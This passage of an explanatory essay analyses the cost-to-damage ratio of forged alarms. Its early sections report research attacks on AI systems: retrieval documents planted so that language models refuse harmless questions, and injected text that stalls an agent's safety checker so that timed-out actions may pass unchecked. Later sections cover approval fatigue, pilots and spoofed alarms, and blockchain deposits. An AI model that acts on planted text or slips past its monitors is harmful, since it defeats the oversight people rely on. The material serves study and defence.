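Li and colleagues also developed an attack that still works on newer models. It targets systems that look up documents and pass them to a language model with the user's question. Some of these systems draw on sites that accept contributions from strangers, such as Wikipedia and Reddit. The attacker writes one document for each question they want to block and adds it to the collection. The document makes a harmless subject look risky to discuss, so the model refuses because of its safety training, without being told to.

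The experiment tested nine models on 200 questions from each of three public collections. Between 46% and 95% of the questions that a model could normally answer went unanswered, depending on the model and the collection. GPT-5.2 was among the most affected, at 76%, 69% and 95% on the three collections. In the first two, most of the cases where GPT-5.2 still answered happened because the system never retrieved the planted document. When the system did retrieve it, the model refused more than nine times out of ten.

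The attacker doesn't need to know which model the system uses. Li and colleagues prepared the documents on a separate model, without testing them on the target. Documents prepared on Llama 3 8B still made GPT-5.2 refuse 83% of the time, apparently because companies train their models to refuse the same kinds of request. A document that causes one model to misjudge danger is therefore likely to work on competing models too, which spreads the work of preparing it over many targets.

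Each document took an average of nine model calls and about 17,000 tokens, the word fragments AI companies use to price text. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that is 17 cents. If three attempts in four succeed, a blocked question costs about 23 cents. The older gibberish method, which was less effective, needed 3.5 million tokens per document, or about $35 at the same price. These figures don't include the work of getting a document into the collection and keeping it there.

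The damage depends on how many people ask the question. Suppose each person loses a minute finding the answer elsewhere, and a minute is worth 25 cents. If one person asks before a moderator removes the document, the leverage ratio is about 1. If a thousand people ask, it is about 1,100. The study used a fixed list of questions, so it doesn't measure how many people an attacker could reach or how long a planted document would last on a real site. Li and colleagues kept their documents out of public collections.

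They also tested six defences, including a filter for hidden instructions and a fake-news detector, but none worked consistently. The detector reduced GPT-5.2's refusal rate from 76% to 54% on one collection but had almost no effect on another.

### Stalling the safety checker

An attacker can also stall an agent without causing a refusal. Many agents can't act until a second model has checked the proposed action, as in Claude Code's auto mode. If the checker takes ten minutes, the agent waits ten minutes, even if the verdict is "safe".

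Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, planted text in material that an agent would read, such as a web page or a file, to make the agent's checker produce a very long analysis. Across eight checker models, the analysis was 13 to 63 times as long as it was with harmless text of the same length. Six older methods of slowing down language models made it at most 1.2 times as long, mostly because a checker inspects an irrelevant puzzle instead of trying to solve it.

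The longest delay, an extreme case, came in a system of several cooperating agents, where one check took more than twelve minutes, 148 times the normal time. Attacks sent the same way, in a message from one agent to another, multiplied the delay by 8 on average. For an agent shopping on the web, the average check time rose from 1.3 seconds to 35.

The planted text also delayed agents that had never read it. When several agents shared one checker, those queued behind the stalled agent waited about two minutes each, and the whole system completed 23% less work. S therefore depends on how many others are in the queue, as it did for Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout.

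The attacker's costs are unusually well documented. Producing a new version of the attack text cost 46 cents with the most thorough method and 7 cents with a cheaper one. For a programming agent, Zhou and colleagues estimate that one poisoned file raises the time spent on safety checks from about 2.3 minutes per task to more than 59 minutes. Based on their figures, the checker would write roughly 31,000 extra tokens, which cost 31 cents at $10 per million. If the agent works overnight and the delay costs nothing, a 7-cent file has a leverage ratio of about 4.5 for one task. If a programmer paid $50 an hour has to wait, the ratio is almost 700.

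Both figures exclude the initial search for text that works and the effort of getting the file into someone's project. But once there, the file can slow down every later task until someone removes it. Zhou and colleagues ran this test on OpenHands, a freely available programming agent, because commercial agents don't reveal what their checkers write.

They warn that a more capable checker may stall for longer because it follows the planted text more closely, but their own results are mixed. The same web page made checks take 28 times as long with GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, but only 7 times as long with DeepSeek-R1, which was built for long reasoning.

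### What a time limit changes

The obvious remedy is to give the checker a time limit, such as 30 seconds. Zhou and colleagues tried this with the shopping agent on ten tasks, once allowing all actions whose checks timed out and once blocking them.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Tokens the checker used per task |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 793 |
| Attack, no time limit | 4 of 10 | 31,203 |
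| Attack, allow after 30 seconds | 6 of 10 | 2,409 |
| Attack, block after 30 seconds | 3 of 10 | 5,644 |

With only ten tasks, the differences in the middle column could easily be due to chance. The limit did cut the checker's extra work by more than 80%, as the right-hand column shows.

An unfinished check gives no verdict, so the operator has to decide in advance whether to allow or block unchecked actions. When the system allowed them, the agent entered payment details and submitted an order after ten of its eleven checks had timed out. An attacker could therefore get a harmful action through by stalling the checker. When the system blocked unchecked actions, it stopped 34 of 55 actions, a result that an attacker seeking needless stops would want.

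The caution threshold still applies when a check times out, but the chance that the unchecked action is dangerous is hard to estimate because the attacker decides which checks time out. Someone who only wants to cause stops will stall the checker on harmless actions, while a thief will stall it on the action that carries out the theft. Changing the time limit from 10 seconds to 60 makes the agent wait longer at each timeout, but the operator still has to choose whether to block or allow the action.

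### The cases compared

The first three cases in this table happened outside the laboratory, but the third has no reported stop outside a researcher's test of the malware. The other three are experiments. The ratios use the assumed prices and times given above.

| Case | What the attacker needed | What stopped | For how long | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test string on a talk page (clawtom) | A Wikipedia account and a public line of text | One agent's scheduled runs | At least the twelve hours of debugging | About 144, counting only time |
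| Test string on a blog (Aphyr) | Control of the website | Chats in which Claude read a page | Until the user started a new chat | Unknown |
| Weapons text in malware (Cohen) | A passage added to the file | AI analysis of the file, in tests | Until another tool or a person looked | Unknown |
| Short text against Llama Guard 3 (Zhang and colleagues) | The filter's parameters and a way into the victim's requests | Over 97% of requests | Until someone removed the text | Unknown |
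| Planted document (Li and colleagues) | Permission to add a document, and about 17 cents | 46% to 95% of the chosen questions | Until someone removed the document | 1 with one reader, 1,100 with a thousand |
| Stalled checker (Zhou and colleagues) | Text in something the agent reads, at 7 to 46 cents per version | Every action awaiting a check | Up to twelve minutes per check | 4.5 to almost 700 per programming task |

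The ratios can't be ranked. The first compares two people's time, while the last two divide an assumed loss by the price of tokens. None includes the risk of punishment, which made up most of the attacker's estimated cost in the Polish train case. Pasting a line on a talk page probably carries very little risk, but breaking into someone's computer to change a template could lead to prison.

S is the least well-supported number in every case. For the Wikipedia attack, we don't know how many runs were lost or what the work was worth. For the websites, nobody knows how many chats ended. For the malware, we don't know how many companies' scanners stopped, or how many of those companies then installed the file. The experiments measure refusals and delays precisely, but they involved no customers, so they can't show what an hour without the system would cost a hospital or a bank.

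Incident reports may not fill these gaps soon, because an operator has to notice a needless stop before anyone can report it. The agent on Wikipedia took twelve hours to diagnose even though somebody was looking for the problem. An audit that ends early but appears complete might never be investigated.

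## What repeated false alarms do to the safeguard itself

A forged alarm can keep doing damage after the stop ends. After several false alarms, people start to doubt the alarm and may ignore it, make it less sensitive or switch it off. During that time, they are less likely to stop for a real danger. An estimate of S should therefore include the protection the victims lose afterwards.

The attacker only has to forge the alarms, and the victims then weaken the safeguard themselves. A real danger may later arise by chance, or an attacker who wants to cause real harm can wait until the safeguard is off and strike.

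### Adding the lost protection to S

The extra loss is

real dangers during the period of distrust × fall in the chance of stopping for each one × H

minus whatever the victims save by having fewer accidental stops.

For the taxi company, this comes to $80,000, the alarm's usual value, for every month that the monitor is off. Suppose the staff lose patience and switch it off after five forged alarms, on which the saboteur has spent $25:

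| How long the monitor stays off | Cost of the five stops | Lost protection | Damage per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | $5,000 | $0 | 200 |
| One month | $5,000 | $80,000 | 3,400 |
| Three months | $5,000 | $240,000 | 9,800 |

Five forgeries a month is far below the 80 or so at which ignoring the alarms would do less harm than responding to them. The staff also go without the monitor's protection until somebody switches it back on, which may be long after the saboteur has left.

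Once the monitor is switched off, a saboteur who puts a real obstacle in the road can expect to cause $100,000 of damage instead of about $10,000.

### Thirty pilots in a simulator

The staff's limit of five alarms is invented, but an experiment has tested how many false alarms highly trained people will put up with. Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues recruited 30 pilots qualified to fly the Airbus A320 for *A View from the Cockpit* (2020). Each pilot made short flights in a simulator while the experimenters imitated radio attacks on three of the aircraft's systems. Like the receivers on the Polish trains, these systems can't check who sent a signal. The equipment for a powerful attack would cost under $15,000, and a basic version with less range would cost under $3,000.

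One attack targeted the collision-avoidance system, which tracks nearby aircraft by radio. If one comes too close, the system issues an order to climb, descend or hold a steady vertical speed, which the pilot must obey within seconds. The experimenters tried to trigger ten alerts per flight with nonexistent aircraft.

All but one of the pilots followed these orders for as long as they left the system fully on. On average they obeyed 4.5 of them before turning it down to a mode that reports traffic but gives no orders. In the end 26 of the 30 had turned it down or off, including 11 who had switched it off completely. Six made extra manoeuvres of their own to avoid the false traffic, and at least two flew back to the airport they had left. (The paper gives the number as two in one place and four in another.)

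One pilot described the effect as "crying wolf". Some said they normally receive at most one such order a year, so several in half an hour were an obvious sign that something was wrong. But the pilots had no checklist for false orders, and each one distracted them from the rest of the flight. In real airspace, a needless climb could also bring the aircraft close to another one and set off an alarm there.

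The second system warns pilots that they are about to hit the ground. When it gave a false warning about 500 feet above the ground, just before landing, 20 of the 30 pilots abandoned the landing and climbed away. Eleven of those 20 switched the system off after this one false warning, before their second approach. The warning sounded again for the other nine. Eight landed anyway, and one climbed away again and then switched the system off, bringing the total who did so to 12.

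In the third attack, which involved no alarm, the experimenters moved the radio beam that landing systems use to show pilots the correct angle of descent, so that it led to the far end of the runway. Of the 30 pilots, 26 abandoned their first landing, on average about a mile from the runway, and three of them abandoned the second as well. Afterwards, 11 stopped using the landing system altogether, and eight used only the part that keeps the aircraft in line with the runway.

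Together, the three attacks produced the following results:

| System attacked | Pilots who abandoned the first landing | Pilots who switched it off or gave it up | Pilots who thought the attack made the flight less safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Not applicable | 11 | 28 |
| Ground warning | 20 | 12 | 14 |
| Landing guidance | 26 | 11 | 19 |

In each case, more than a third of the pilots ended up without the system. Most of those who switched off the ground warning said they were sure where they were, and the land around the airport was fairly flat. By then they had reason to think the warning was very unlikely to be real, and the noise was making it harder to land. But a pilot who switches the system off also loses its true warnings, and none of the 12 said they would trust it later in the flight.

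An abandoned landing costs a Boeing 737 about $216 in extra fuel, including the second approach, according to figures that Smith and colleagues collected. An attacker with $15,000 worth of equipment would have to cause about 70 of them before the extra fuel cost as much as the equipment. Diverting a flight to another airport costs £10,000 to £80,000. The lost protection could cost more than all of this if a real aircraft came too close while the system was off, but the experiment can't be used to estimate that cost because it included only false dangers.

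The simulator also differed considerably from a real cockpit. It used two gaming computers with general-purpose controls and a model of a different Airbus, and each pilot flew alone, whereas an airliner has two pilots. Eight of the pilots felt heavily limited by the set-up, and 18 felt somewhat limited. The pilots knew that the study was about cyberattacks, which may have made them suspicious sooner than they would be at work, and they all faced the attacks in the same order. All 30 said they would have reacted to the false traffic in the same way in a real aircraft, but they were answering the person running the experiment, which may have influenced what they said. Each attack lasted for only one short session, so nobody knows whether their distrust would have lasted until the next day.

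### An alarm that changes

If victims learn to ignore a false alarm, the attacker can switch to a different one. Fork-tailed drongos, an African bird, steal food this way. They follow other animals, such as meerkats and birds called pied babblers, and call out when a predator approaches, which sends the other animals running for cover. But when one of these animals finds a large piece of food, a drongo may give the alarm with no predator in sight and take whatever the victim drops.

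Biologists watched 64 wild drongos in the Kalahari Desert for nearly 850 hours and recorded 688 attempted thefts. Stolen food made up 23% of the drongos' diet by weight. Each bird had between 9 and 32 types of alarm call, averaging 17, and most of the types the biologists recorded imitated other species' alarms.

To find out why drongos need so many alarm calls, the biologists gave food to 22 babblers and played each of them three recorded alarms, 20 minutes apart. When all three were the same, the babblers returned to their food sooner after the third than after the first. When the third was different, they stayed away as long as they had after the first. This held whether the recordings switched from the drongo's own alarm to an imitation of a starling's or the other way round.

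Wild drongos take advantage of this. In 151 repeat attempts to rob the same target, drongos changed their call about three-quarters of the time. They were more likely to change it after a failed attempt, when a new call worked better than the old one.

A babbler that ignored every alarm would keep its food but might not notice a hawk. The drongos' true alarms also let babblers spend less time watching for predators and more time eating. So false alarms keep working partly because many alarms are true. The taxi company is in a similar position, since real children sometimes run into the road.

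Suppose the company's vehicles start to ignore a kind of evidence after fakes of it have fooled them three times, and the saboteur can fake 17 kinds, like an average drongo. The saboteur can then cause 51 stops, costing the company $51,000. By the end, the vehicles ignore 17 kinds of evidence that might one day be real. They would have lost much less protection if they had learned to tell fake evidence from real, for example by the edge of the cardboard.

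The babblers heard only three calls in each test, so the experiment doesn't show how long a drongo can keep fooling them. The biologists expect that victims may eventually get used to every call in a drongo's repertoire. An attacker who can invent new false alarms isn't limited to a fixed repertoire, but each new one adds to the trigger cost, k.

### Feints that use up attention

People who trust every alarm can also miss a real one when too many arrive at once. *RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) models an attacker who deliberately overloads the staff who monitor alerts at an industrial plant. The attacker mixes real attacks with feints meant to set off alerts. For example, the attacker might repeatedly try to log in to a database with the wrong password while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor.

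In the simulation, a new feint or real attack arrives every 6 to 15 seconds on average, but the operator needs 15 to 20 seconds to check an alert caused by a real attack. New alerts keep arriving before the operator has finished checking the last one. The proposed defence temporarily makes some alerts less noticeable so that the operator can check one properly. This reduced the expected loss by up to 20%, but left some alerts unchecked.

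The attacker's budget limits how much attention feints can use up. Huang and Zhu assume that a real attack costs 4 cents and that the attacker can spend $270 a day. If a feint costs a tenth as much as a real attack, an attacker who spends the whole budget on feints can afford 67,500 a day, or one every 1.3 seconds. In that case, the attacker does more damage by relying more heavily on feints. If a feint costs half as much, the attacker can afford only 13,500 a day, or one every 6.4 seconds, and does the most damage with roughly equal numbers of feints and real attacks.

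Sending alerts faster does more damage but also costs more, so the most destructive attack may be too expensive to carry out. The model's assumed prices also leave out the cost of breaking into the plant's network, which its attacker has to do before sending any feints. Huang and Zhu based the operator's behaviour, including the effects of stress on performance, on earlier psychology research and did not test the model on people.

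Security teams have too many alerts even without feints. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) proposes measuring the problem by the share of alerts that nobody looks at, the false positive rate, and the fall in analysts' accuracy during a shift. The fall in accuracy comes closest to the lost protection in S, because it shows how much worse analysts have become at recognizing a real attack. Some teams now pass alerts to language models. According to *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), analysts who do this worry less about false positives and more about attacks they might miss by relying too much on the model.

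In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a similar problem among people who approve an AI agent's actions. If reviewers tire as the simulation assumes, sending them more actions to review eventually makes the system less safe.

### People who approve an AI agent's actions

Many AI agents ask a person for permission before running a command or changing a file. Each request briefly stops the agent, and most of the actions turn out to be harmless. As a result, people can stop reviewing closely what they approve, which Anthropic calls "approval fatigue."

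The largest experiment on this involved 1,053 professional testers whom Anthropic hired for a coding study in 2026. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% refused when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

Some of that is probably fatigue, though people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth request sooner, which might explain part of the fall. But 83% of the testers approved the dangerous command even when they were fresh, so an attacker who first made the agent send 50 harmless requests would raise the chance of approval only from 83% to 95%. The pilots had much more protection to lose, because they started out obeying nearly every order from the collision-avoidance system.

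The testers may have been less careful than usual, because a mistake in the test environment couldn't damage anything of their own. Anthropic also had a product to promote. It published the figures when it made the automatic check the default in Claude Code, and reported that it blocked 89% of the same commands. The software blogger Simon Willison agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but pointed out that the automatic check still let 11% through.

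Records of real work show a similar trend. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. The average number of comments they left on specific lines of code fell by 22%.

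Reviewers may have approved more of the agents' code because it had improved, which would have been reasonable. Yu and colleagues couldn't rule this out because they had no direct measure of the code's quality. They think habit is more likely because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same months, so the reviewers hadn't just become more lenient in general.

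For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. About a third of the survey respondents said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but said the requests were all similar and "after that, I stopped caring".

Their attention returned when something looked different. In the same survey, 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. The babblers also reacted more strongly to an unfamiliar call. So an attacker who wants people to stop needs a new kind of alarm, while one who wants a harmful command approved needs to make it look like the routine requests people have been approving.

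Knowing about the risk doesn't seem to be enough to make developers review agents' actions closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 70% among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, though hearing about problems probably doesn't itself make anyone careless. Even among developers who carefully read most or all of the code agents wrote for them, 61% often approved some actions without a close look.

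If fatigue were the only problem, people who saw fewer requests should judge each one better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested different ways of giving permission on 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated agent for 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group reviewed every action separately. Another first set general rules, such as requiring the agent to ask before spending money, and then saw an average of 10.9 requests.

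The group that received fewer requests blocked 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach. Its members had mostly told the agent to ask them first, and they approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. The two groups' procedures differed in other ways too, and 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone. But the result suggests that people also approve bad requests because they can't tell that anything is wrong, and a forger could exploit that without tiring them out.

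*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output and checking whether reviewers notice them, which operators can use to measure how much protection they have lost to false alarms. Suppose a company's reviewers catch 60% of planted errors in a normal week and 40% after a week of forged alarms. If the agent attempts two dangerous actions a week and each one that gets through costs $10,000, the forged alarms cost the company an extra $4,000 a week on average until the reviewers recover. These figures are invented, but a company could measure the two percentages.

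Many users go further and turn the requests off. In Anthropic's data, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and in 80 of them the user had allowed all actions without review. These users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. Ordinary use of their agents led them to do this, so someone who could plant text that made an agent ask more questions might lead other users to do it sooner.

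## Changing the two costs: cheaper stops and more expensive triggers

An operator can reduce the leverage ratio, S/k, by lowering S, the cost of a false stop, or raising k, the adversary's cost of triggering one. For instance, slowing down instead of stopping completely would lower S, and waiting for a second sensor to confirm the danger would raise k. Halving S reduces the ratio as much as doubling k. But lowering S also changes how often the system should stop, because S appears in the caution threshold, S/(S + H), and k doesn't.

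### Cheaper stops mean more of them

Suppose the taxi company cuts the cost of a needless stop from $1,000 to $100. Its threshold falls from about 1% to 0.1%, so the vehicles should stop for weaker evidence.

Suppose also that the monitor has a more sensitive setting, which catches 99% of real dangers instead of 90% but sounds on 0.5% of safe trips instead of 0.1%. In 10,000 trips, this setting adds 40 false alarms and catches 0.09 more dangers on average. Each extra alarm has about a 0.2% chance of being real, which is too low to justify a $1,000 stop but high enough to justify a $100 one.

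| Cost of a stop | Monitor setting | Needless stops a month | Cost of needless stops | Cost of missed dangers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Normal | 10 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| $1,000 | Sensitive | 50 | $50,000 | $1,000 | $51,000 |
| $100 | Normal | 10 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| $100 | Sensitive | 50 | $5,000 | $1,000 | $6,000 |

The company should switch to the sensitive setting. Its vehicles will then stop five times as often, but the total cost of the stops will fall by half, and the company will miss fewer dangers.

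If the company keeps the normal setting, a forged alarm still costs a saboteur $5, and the ratio falls from 200 to 20. The rival taxi company, which gains two cents for every dollar the fleet loses, would earn only $2 from each $5 alarm and give up. But a more sensitive monitor is probably easier to fool. If a cruder $1 fake is enough, the ratio is 100 and the rival makes a profit again. Fifty of these fakes a month would cancel the $5,000 that the sensitive setting saves the company. So before it changes the setting, the company needs to know how much the cheapest successful fake will cost afterwards.

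Cheaper stops also slightly increase the most a company can lose to forged alarms if it is free to ignore them. At the normal setting, the alarm is now worth $89,000 a month instead of $80,000, because obeying it costs less. But the saboteur would need 890 cardboard figures to destroy that value, up from 80.

In the extreme case, the response to an alarm does no harm. Lakshminarayana and colleagues simulated a control system that reacts to an alarm by estimating the false part of a sensor reading and subtracting it. If the estimate is perfect and there is no attack, the system subtracts zero, so false alarms do no harm at any threshold. When the estimates were slightly wrong, false alarms did very little harm at the most sensitive setting. With much less accurate estimates, false alarms at that setting did more harm than missed attacks did at a moderate setting.

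Random noise caused the false alarms in this simulation, and Lakshminarayana and colleagues accept that perfect estimates may not be practical. A vehicle in traffic has no response equivalent to subtracting zero, since even slowing down affects the cars behind it.

### How large a deposit has to be

A cardboard figure leaves the taxi company with no one to bill for a false stop, but some alarms come from people who have to identify themselves or at least put money down. Suppose the company opens a phone line on which anyone can stop a vehicle by reporting a danger ahead. A false report costs the caller almost nothing, so k is close to zero.

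The company could ask each caller for a deposit, d, and keep it if the report turns out to be false. Let q be the chance that the company recognizes a false report. A false report then costs the caller qd on average, and it deters anyone for whom

qd > bS

where b is what the caller gains per dollar of damage. Dividing by q gives the smallest deposit that works:

d > bS/q

(For a caller who also gains a fixed amount g from the stop, bS becomes bS + g.) When a stop costs $1,000, the company needs deposits of at least these amounts:

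| Caller | b | If the company recognizes 90% of false reports | If it recognizes 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival taxi company | 0.02 | $22 | $80 |
| Someone who would pay $1 to cost the company $1 | 1 | $1,111 | $4,000 |
| Hostile government | 2 | $2,222 | $8,000 |

Recognition rates can be low even in systems built around penalties. Ethereum takes part of a validator's deposit for certain violations, but He and Li (2022) found in *Contract Enforcement and Decentralized Consensus* that more than 75% of the violations in their data had escaped the penalty. They were still investigating whether the cause was a flaw in the incentives or a software bug.

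### What honest callers pay

An honest caller gets the deposit back only if the company believes them. If the company wrongly rejects one true report in ten, a caller who puts down $80 loses $8 on average, and one who puts down $8,000 loses $800. Many people who see a child near the road don't have $8,000, and the others have no obvious reason to risk that much to help a taxi company.

Each true report that the deposit discourages can cost the company $100,000, as much as 100 needless stops. The deposit therefore has to prevent at least 100 false reports for every true one it discourages.

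The company could pay for true reports. If it rejects a share e of them, an honest caller breaks even when the reward is at least

d × e/(1 − e)

With e at 10%, the reward is about $9 for an $80 deposit and $889 for an $8,000 one. The larger reward might tempt someone to put a real obstacle in the road and then report it.

Better investigation helps because it raises q and lowers e. Cheaper stops help too. If a stop costs $100 instead of $1,000, every deposit in the table falls by a factor of ten.

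### Injunctions and an emergency shutdown

US courts have long required deposits for preliminary injunctions, which can order a company to stop selling a product before the court has decided who is right. Under Rule 65(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the party asking for the injunction must give security in an amount the judge considers proper to cover the costs and damages of any party later found to have been wrongly restrained.

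The security compensates a victim and deters false claims, though a customer who couldn't buy the product gets nothing from it. The judge can adjust the amount to the case, which a fixed deposit doesn't allow. The federal government doesn't have to give security.

MakerDAO, the organization behind the cryptocurrency Dai, imposed a much harsher charge for an emergency stop. Holders of its MKR tokens could shut the system down by depositing enough of them in a program called the Emergency Shutdown Module. MakerDAO's *The Emergency Shutdown Process for Multi-Collateral Dai (MCD)* explains that the module destroyed the tokens immediately, whether or not there was an emergency. The required amount was meant to be significant without being a majority of all tokens, and MakerDAO's *How New Blockchain Apps Make It Easier To Use DeFi* gives the initially proposed amount as 50,000 MKR. In May 2022,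 MakerDAO's *Raise the ESM Minimum Threshold, MKR Vesting, Adjust the lid Parameter* asked token holders to approve an increase from 100,000 to 150,000 MKR.

*Setting the Emergency Shutdown Module (ESM) Threshold* calculates whether requiring a deposit of 150,000 MKR was enough to make an attack unprofitable. In its scenario, an attacker borrows MKR, sells it, triggers the shutdown and buys the tokens back after the price has collapsed. At $1,500 per token, the deposit costs $225 million. The attacker can borrow at most 110,000 tokens, which earns $156.75 million if the price falls to $75, so the attack loses about $68 million. At the earlier requirement of 100,000 MKR, the deposit would have cost $150 million, and the attacker would have made nearly $7 million on the same assumptions.

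The analysis excludes profits from betting on other cryptocurrencies and includes the caveat that a state-backed attacker might not care about the cost. According to the analysis, the deposit probably also discourages honest people, since someone who discovered a critical fault would do better to sell their MKR than to destroy it for everyone's benefit. Nobody had clearly established when a real shutdown would be justified either, so the analysis suggests that the community consider disabling the module.

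### The price of a week's delay

Arbitrum is a network that runs computations for the Ethereum blockchain. People who move money from Arbitrum back to Ethereum wait about seven days, so that anyone has time to dispute a false record of who owns what. A dispute can delay every pending withdrawal by another seven days. Arbitrum returns the deposits of honest participants.

Arbitrum's documentation prices that delay for the worst case, in which everyone wants to withdraw at once. In October 2024, the network held about $3.4 billion for its users. If they could earn 5% a year elsewhere, an extra week would cost them about $3.27 million. Anyone who submits a record must therefore deposit 3,600 ETH, Ethereum's currency, and loses it all if the record proves false. At the documentation's exchange rate, 3,600 ETH was worth about $9.2 million, so users would lose at most about 35 cents for every dollar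 the attacker forfeited. (This counts only the lost interest, and someone who needed the money for a house purchase might lose far more.)

This works because q is close to 1. Ethereum can check for itself the single step of computation on which the two sides disagree.

Honest participants still bear some costs. Opposing a false record requires further deposits of 555 and 79 ETH, about $1.6 million in total. *AIP*, the proposal to adopt the system, originally set these deposits about 75% higher. People who can't afford them can pool their money, using software that doesn't require them to trust one another. The 3,600 ETH also earns nothing while the system holds it. Since ETH could earn 3% to 4% a year elsewhere, the owner loses roughly $280,000 to $370,000 a year. Arbitrum Foundation's *Reimbursing honest party service fees in Arbitrum BoLD* describes a fee meant to make up for this loss.

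Larger deposits would make attacks more expensive relative to defence. With the chosen amounts, an attacker has to spend $6.46 for every dollar the defenders spend. Raising that to $1,000 would require a deposit of a million ETH, or about $2.56 billion, to open a dispute.

A rival design called Dave suggests a deposit of only 3 ETH. Shoup, in *Fraud Proof Protocols*, a post on Arbitrum's own research forum, calculates that an attacker who gives up those 3 ETH can delay withdrawals by an extra 1.75 days. The damage depends on when the attacker strikes:

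| Withdrawals affected | Users' loss | Loss per ETH the attacker gives up |
|---|---|---|
| An average period | 1.4 ETH | 0.5 |
| A single withdrawal of 100,000 ETH | 24 ETH | 8 |
| Everyone withdrawing at once | about 200 ETH | about 67 |

A deposit that covers the average S can still be too small, because an attacker can wait for a large withdrawal. Shoup therefore favours a deposit well above 3 ETH, but admits that some costs of delay are hard to quantify. Another forum contributor replied that such an attacker makes little direct profit. The contributor was unsure how far deposits should go to cover the worst case, since higher deposits also make it harder to take part.

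Shoup also describes a deposit that rises with use, from P for the first use to 2P for the second, 3P for the third, and so on. If the taxi company charged $1 for the first report each month and recognized every false one, the rival, which earns $20 from a stop, would give up at the twentieth report. Two hundred false reports would cost a more determined attacker $20,100. An honest caller would have to deposit only a dollar or two in a quiet month, but $201 right after those 200 false reports.

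*An analysis of griefs and griefing factors* gives two simpler examples from blockchain systems that settle disputes by vote. In Kleros, a party can pay for a larger jury to hear an appeal, and someone who appeals without good reason gives up those fees to delay the decision. On some shared lists, anyone can challenge a new entry by putting down a deposit, which they lose if the vote goes against them. A fixed price like this deters only people who gain less than the price from the delay. Someone who saves $500 by postponing a debt for a month would willingly pay $200 in fees.

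A charge also has to cover the resource the attacker uses up. *Unaligned Incentives* (Kattis, 2025) examined the fees that networks like Arbitrum charge for both computation and data storage. An attacker can fill the data space with transactions that need very little computation, and the fees are too low to prevent the resulting delays.

### When nobody can tell who is at fault

A deposit deters false alarms only if the system can determine who was at fault. Buterin identified a limit on what penalties can achieve when the system can't do this.

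Suppose Alice has to send Bob a message, and the system records that none arrived. Alice may not have sent it, or Bob may be ignoring it to get her into trouble. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the system has to impose the same penalties in both. Say it fines Alice x and Bob y.

- If Alice caused the failure on purpose, she paid x to make Bob lose y, so her griefing factor (the victim's loss divided by the attacker's) is y/x.
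- If Bob caused it, his griefing factor is x/y.

The product of these two numbers is always 1, so they can't both be below 1. If the system fines Alice $100 and Bob $50, Bob can do $2 of damage for every dollar he gives up. Equal fines give both of them a factor of exactly 1, which is the lowest the larger factor can be.

Ethereum has this problem when a validator's vote is missing from a block. The validator may have sent it late, or the block's producer may have left it out. *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors* calculates both griefing factors and confirms that they are reciprocals.

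A factor of 1 would be tolerable in many systems, because it attracts only attackers with a b above 1. But the calculation leaves out everyone except Alice and Bob. If the failure also costs other people S, and the system fines both sides the same amount F, the attacker's factor is

(F + S)/F = 1 + S/F

With an S of $1,000, a fine of $100 gives a factor of 11, and a fine of $10,000 gives 1.1. The larger fine brings the factor close to Buterin's limit, but an innocent person loses $10,000 every time, even when the failure was an accident.

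Buterin's *The governance / fairness tradeoff in Casper* considers whom to fine when half or more of a blockchain's validators may be blocking the others' messages. Fining both sides makes the attack expensive, but honest validators take part voluntarily and will leave if they keep losing money, which makes the next attack easier. Fining only the validators who appear silent may punish the victims of the attack.

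Buterin suggests fining both sides for small failures and limiting the fines for large ones. After a large failure, people would decide which version of the blockchain to follow. He wants to be able to prove that "it costs at least $X to trigger a governance event". A participant in the discussion pointed out that someone could pretend to be a victim, and nobody there had an answer.

Sharing the losses caps the damage. In one simple design, an attacker with half the validators can block the rest at no cost. Buterin shows that if everyone's reward falls whenever votes are missing, the attacker's griefing factor is between 2 and 3.

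*The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* later proved a related result for networks where honest participants may sometimes be offline. If an attacker controls at least half the resources, no design can guarantee that the attack is very expensive for the attacker without also harming honest participants.

Better evidence is the way around these limits. In his 2020 talk *Beyond 51% attacks*, Buterin proposed having many computers record when each block reached them, so that an attacker could no longer pass off deliberate blocking as a slow network. Identifying attackers more reliably would justify heavier penalties. The method assumes that messages between honest computers arrive within a known time.

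Another option is to make the alarm unnecessary. In *Primer on data availability checks*, Feist (2019) considers a participant who warns that part of a block's data is missing. If the data is there when others look, the warning may have been false, or the block's producer may have uploaded the data after the warning. The system can't fairly punish either of them, so anyone could send false warnings without penalty.

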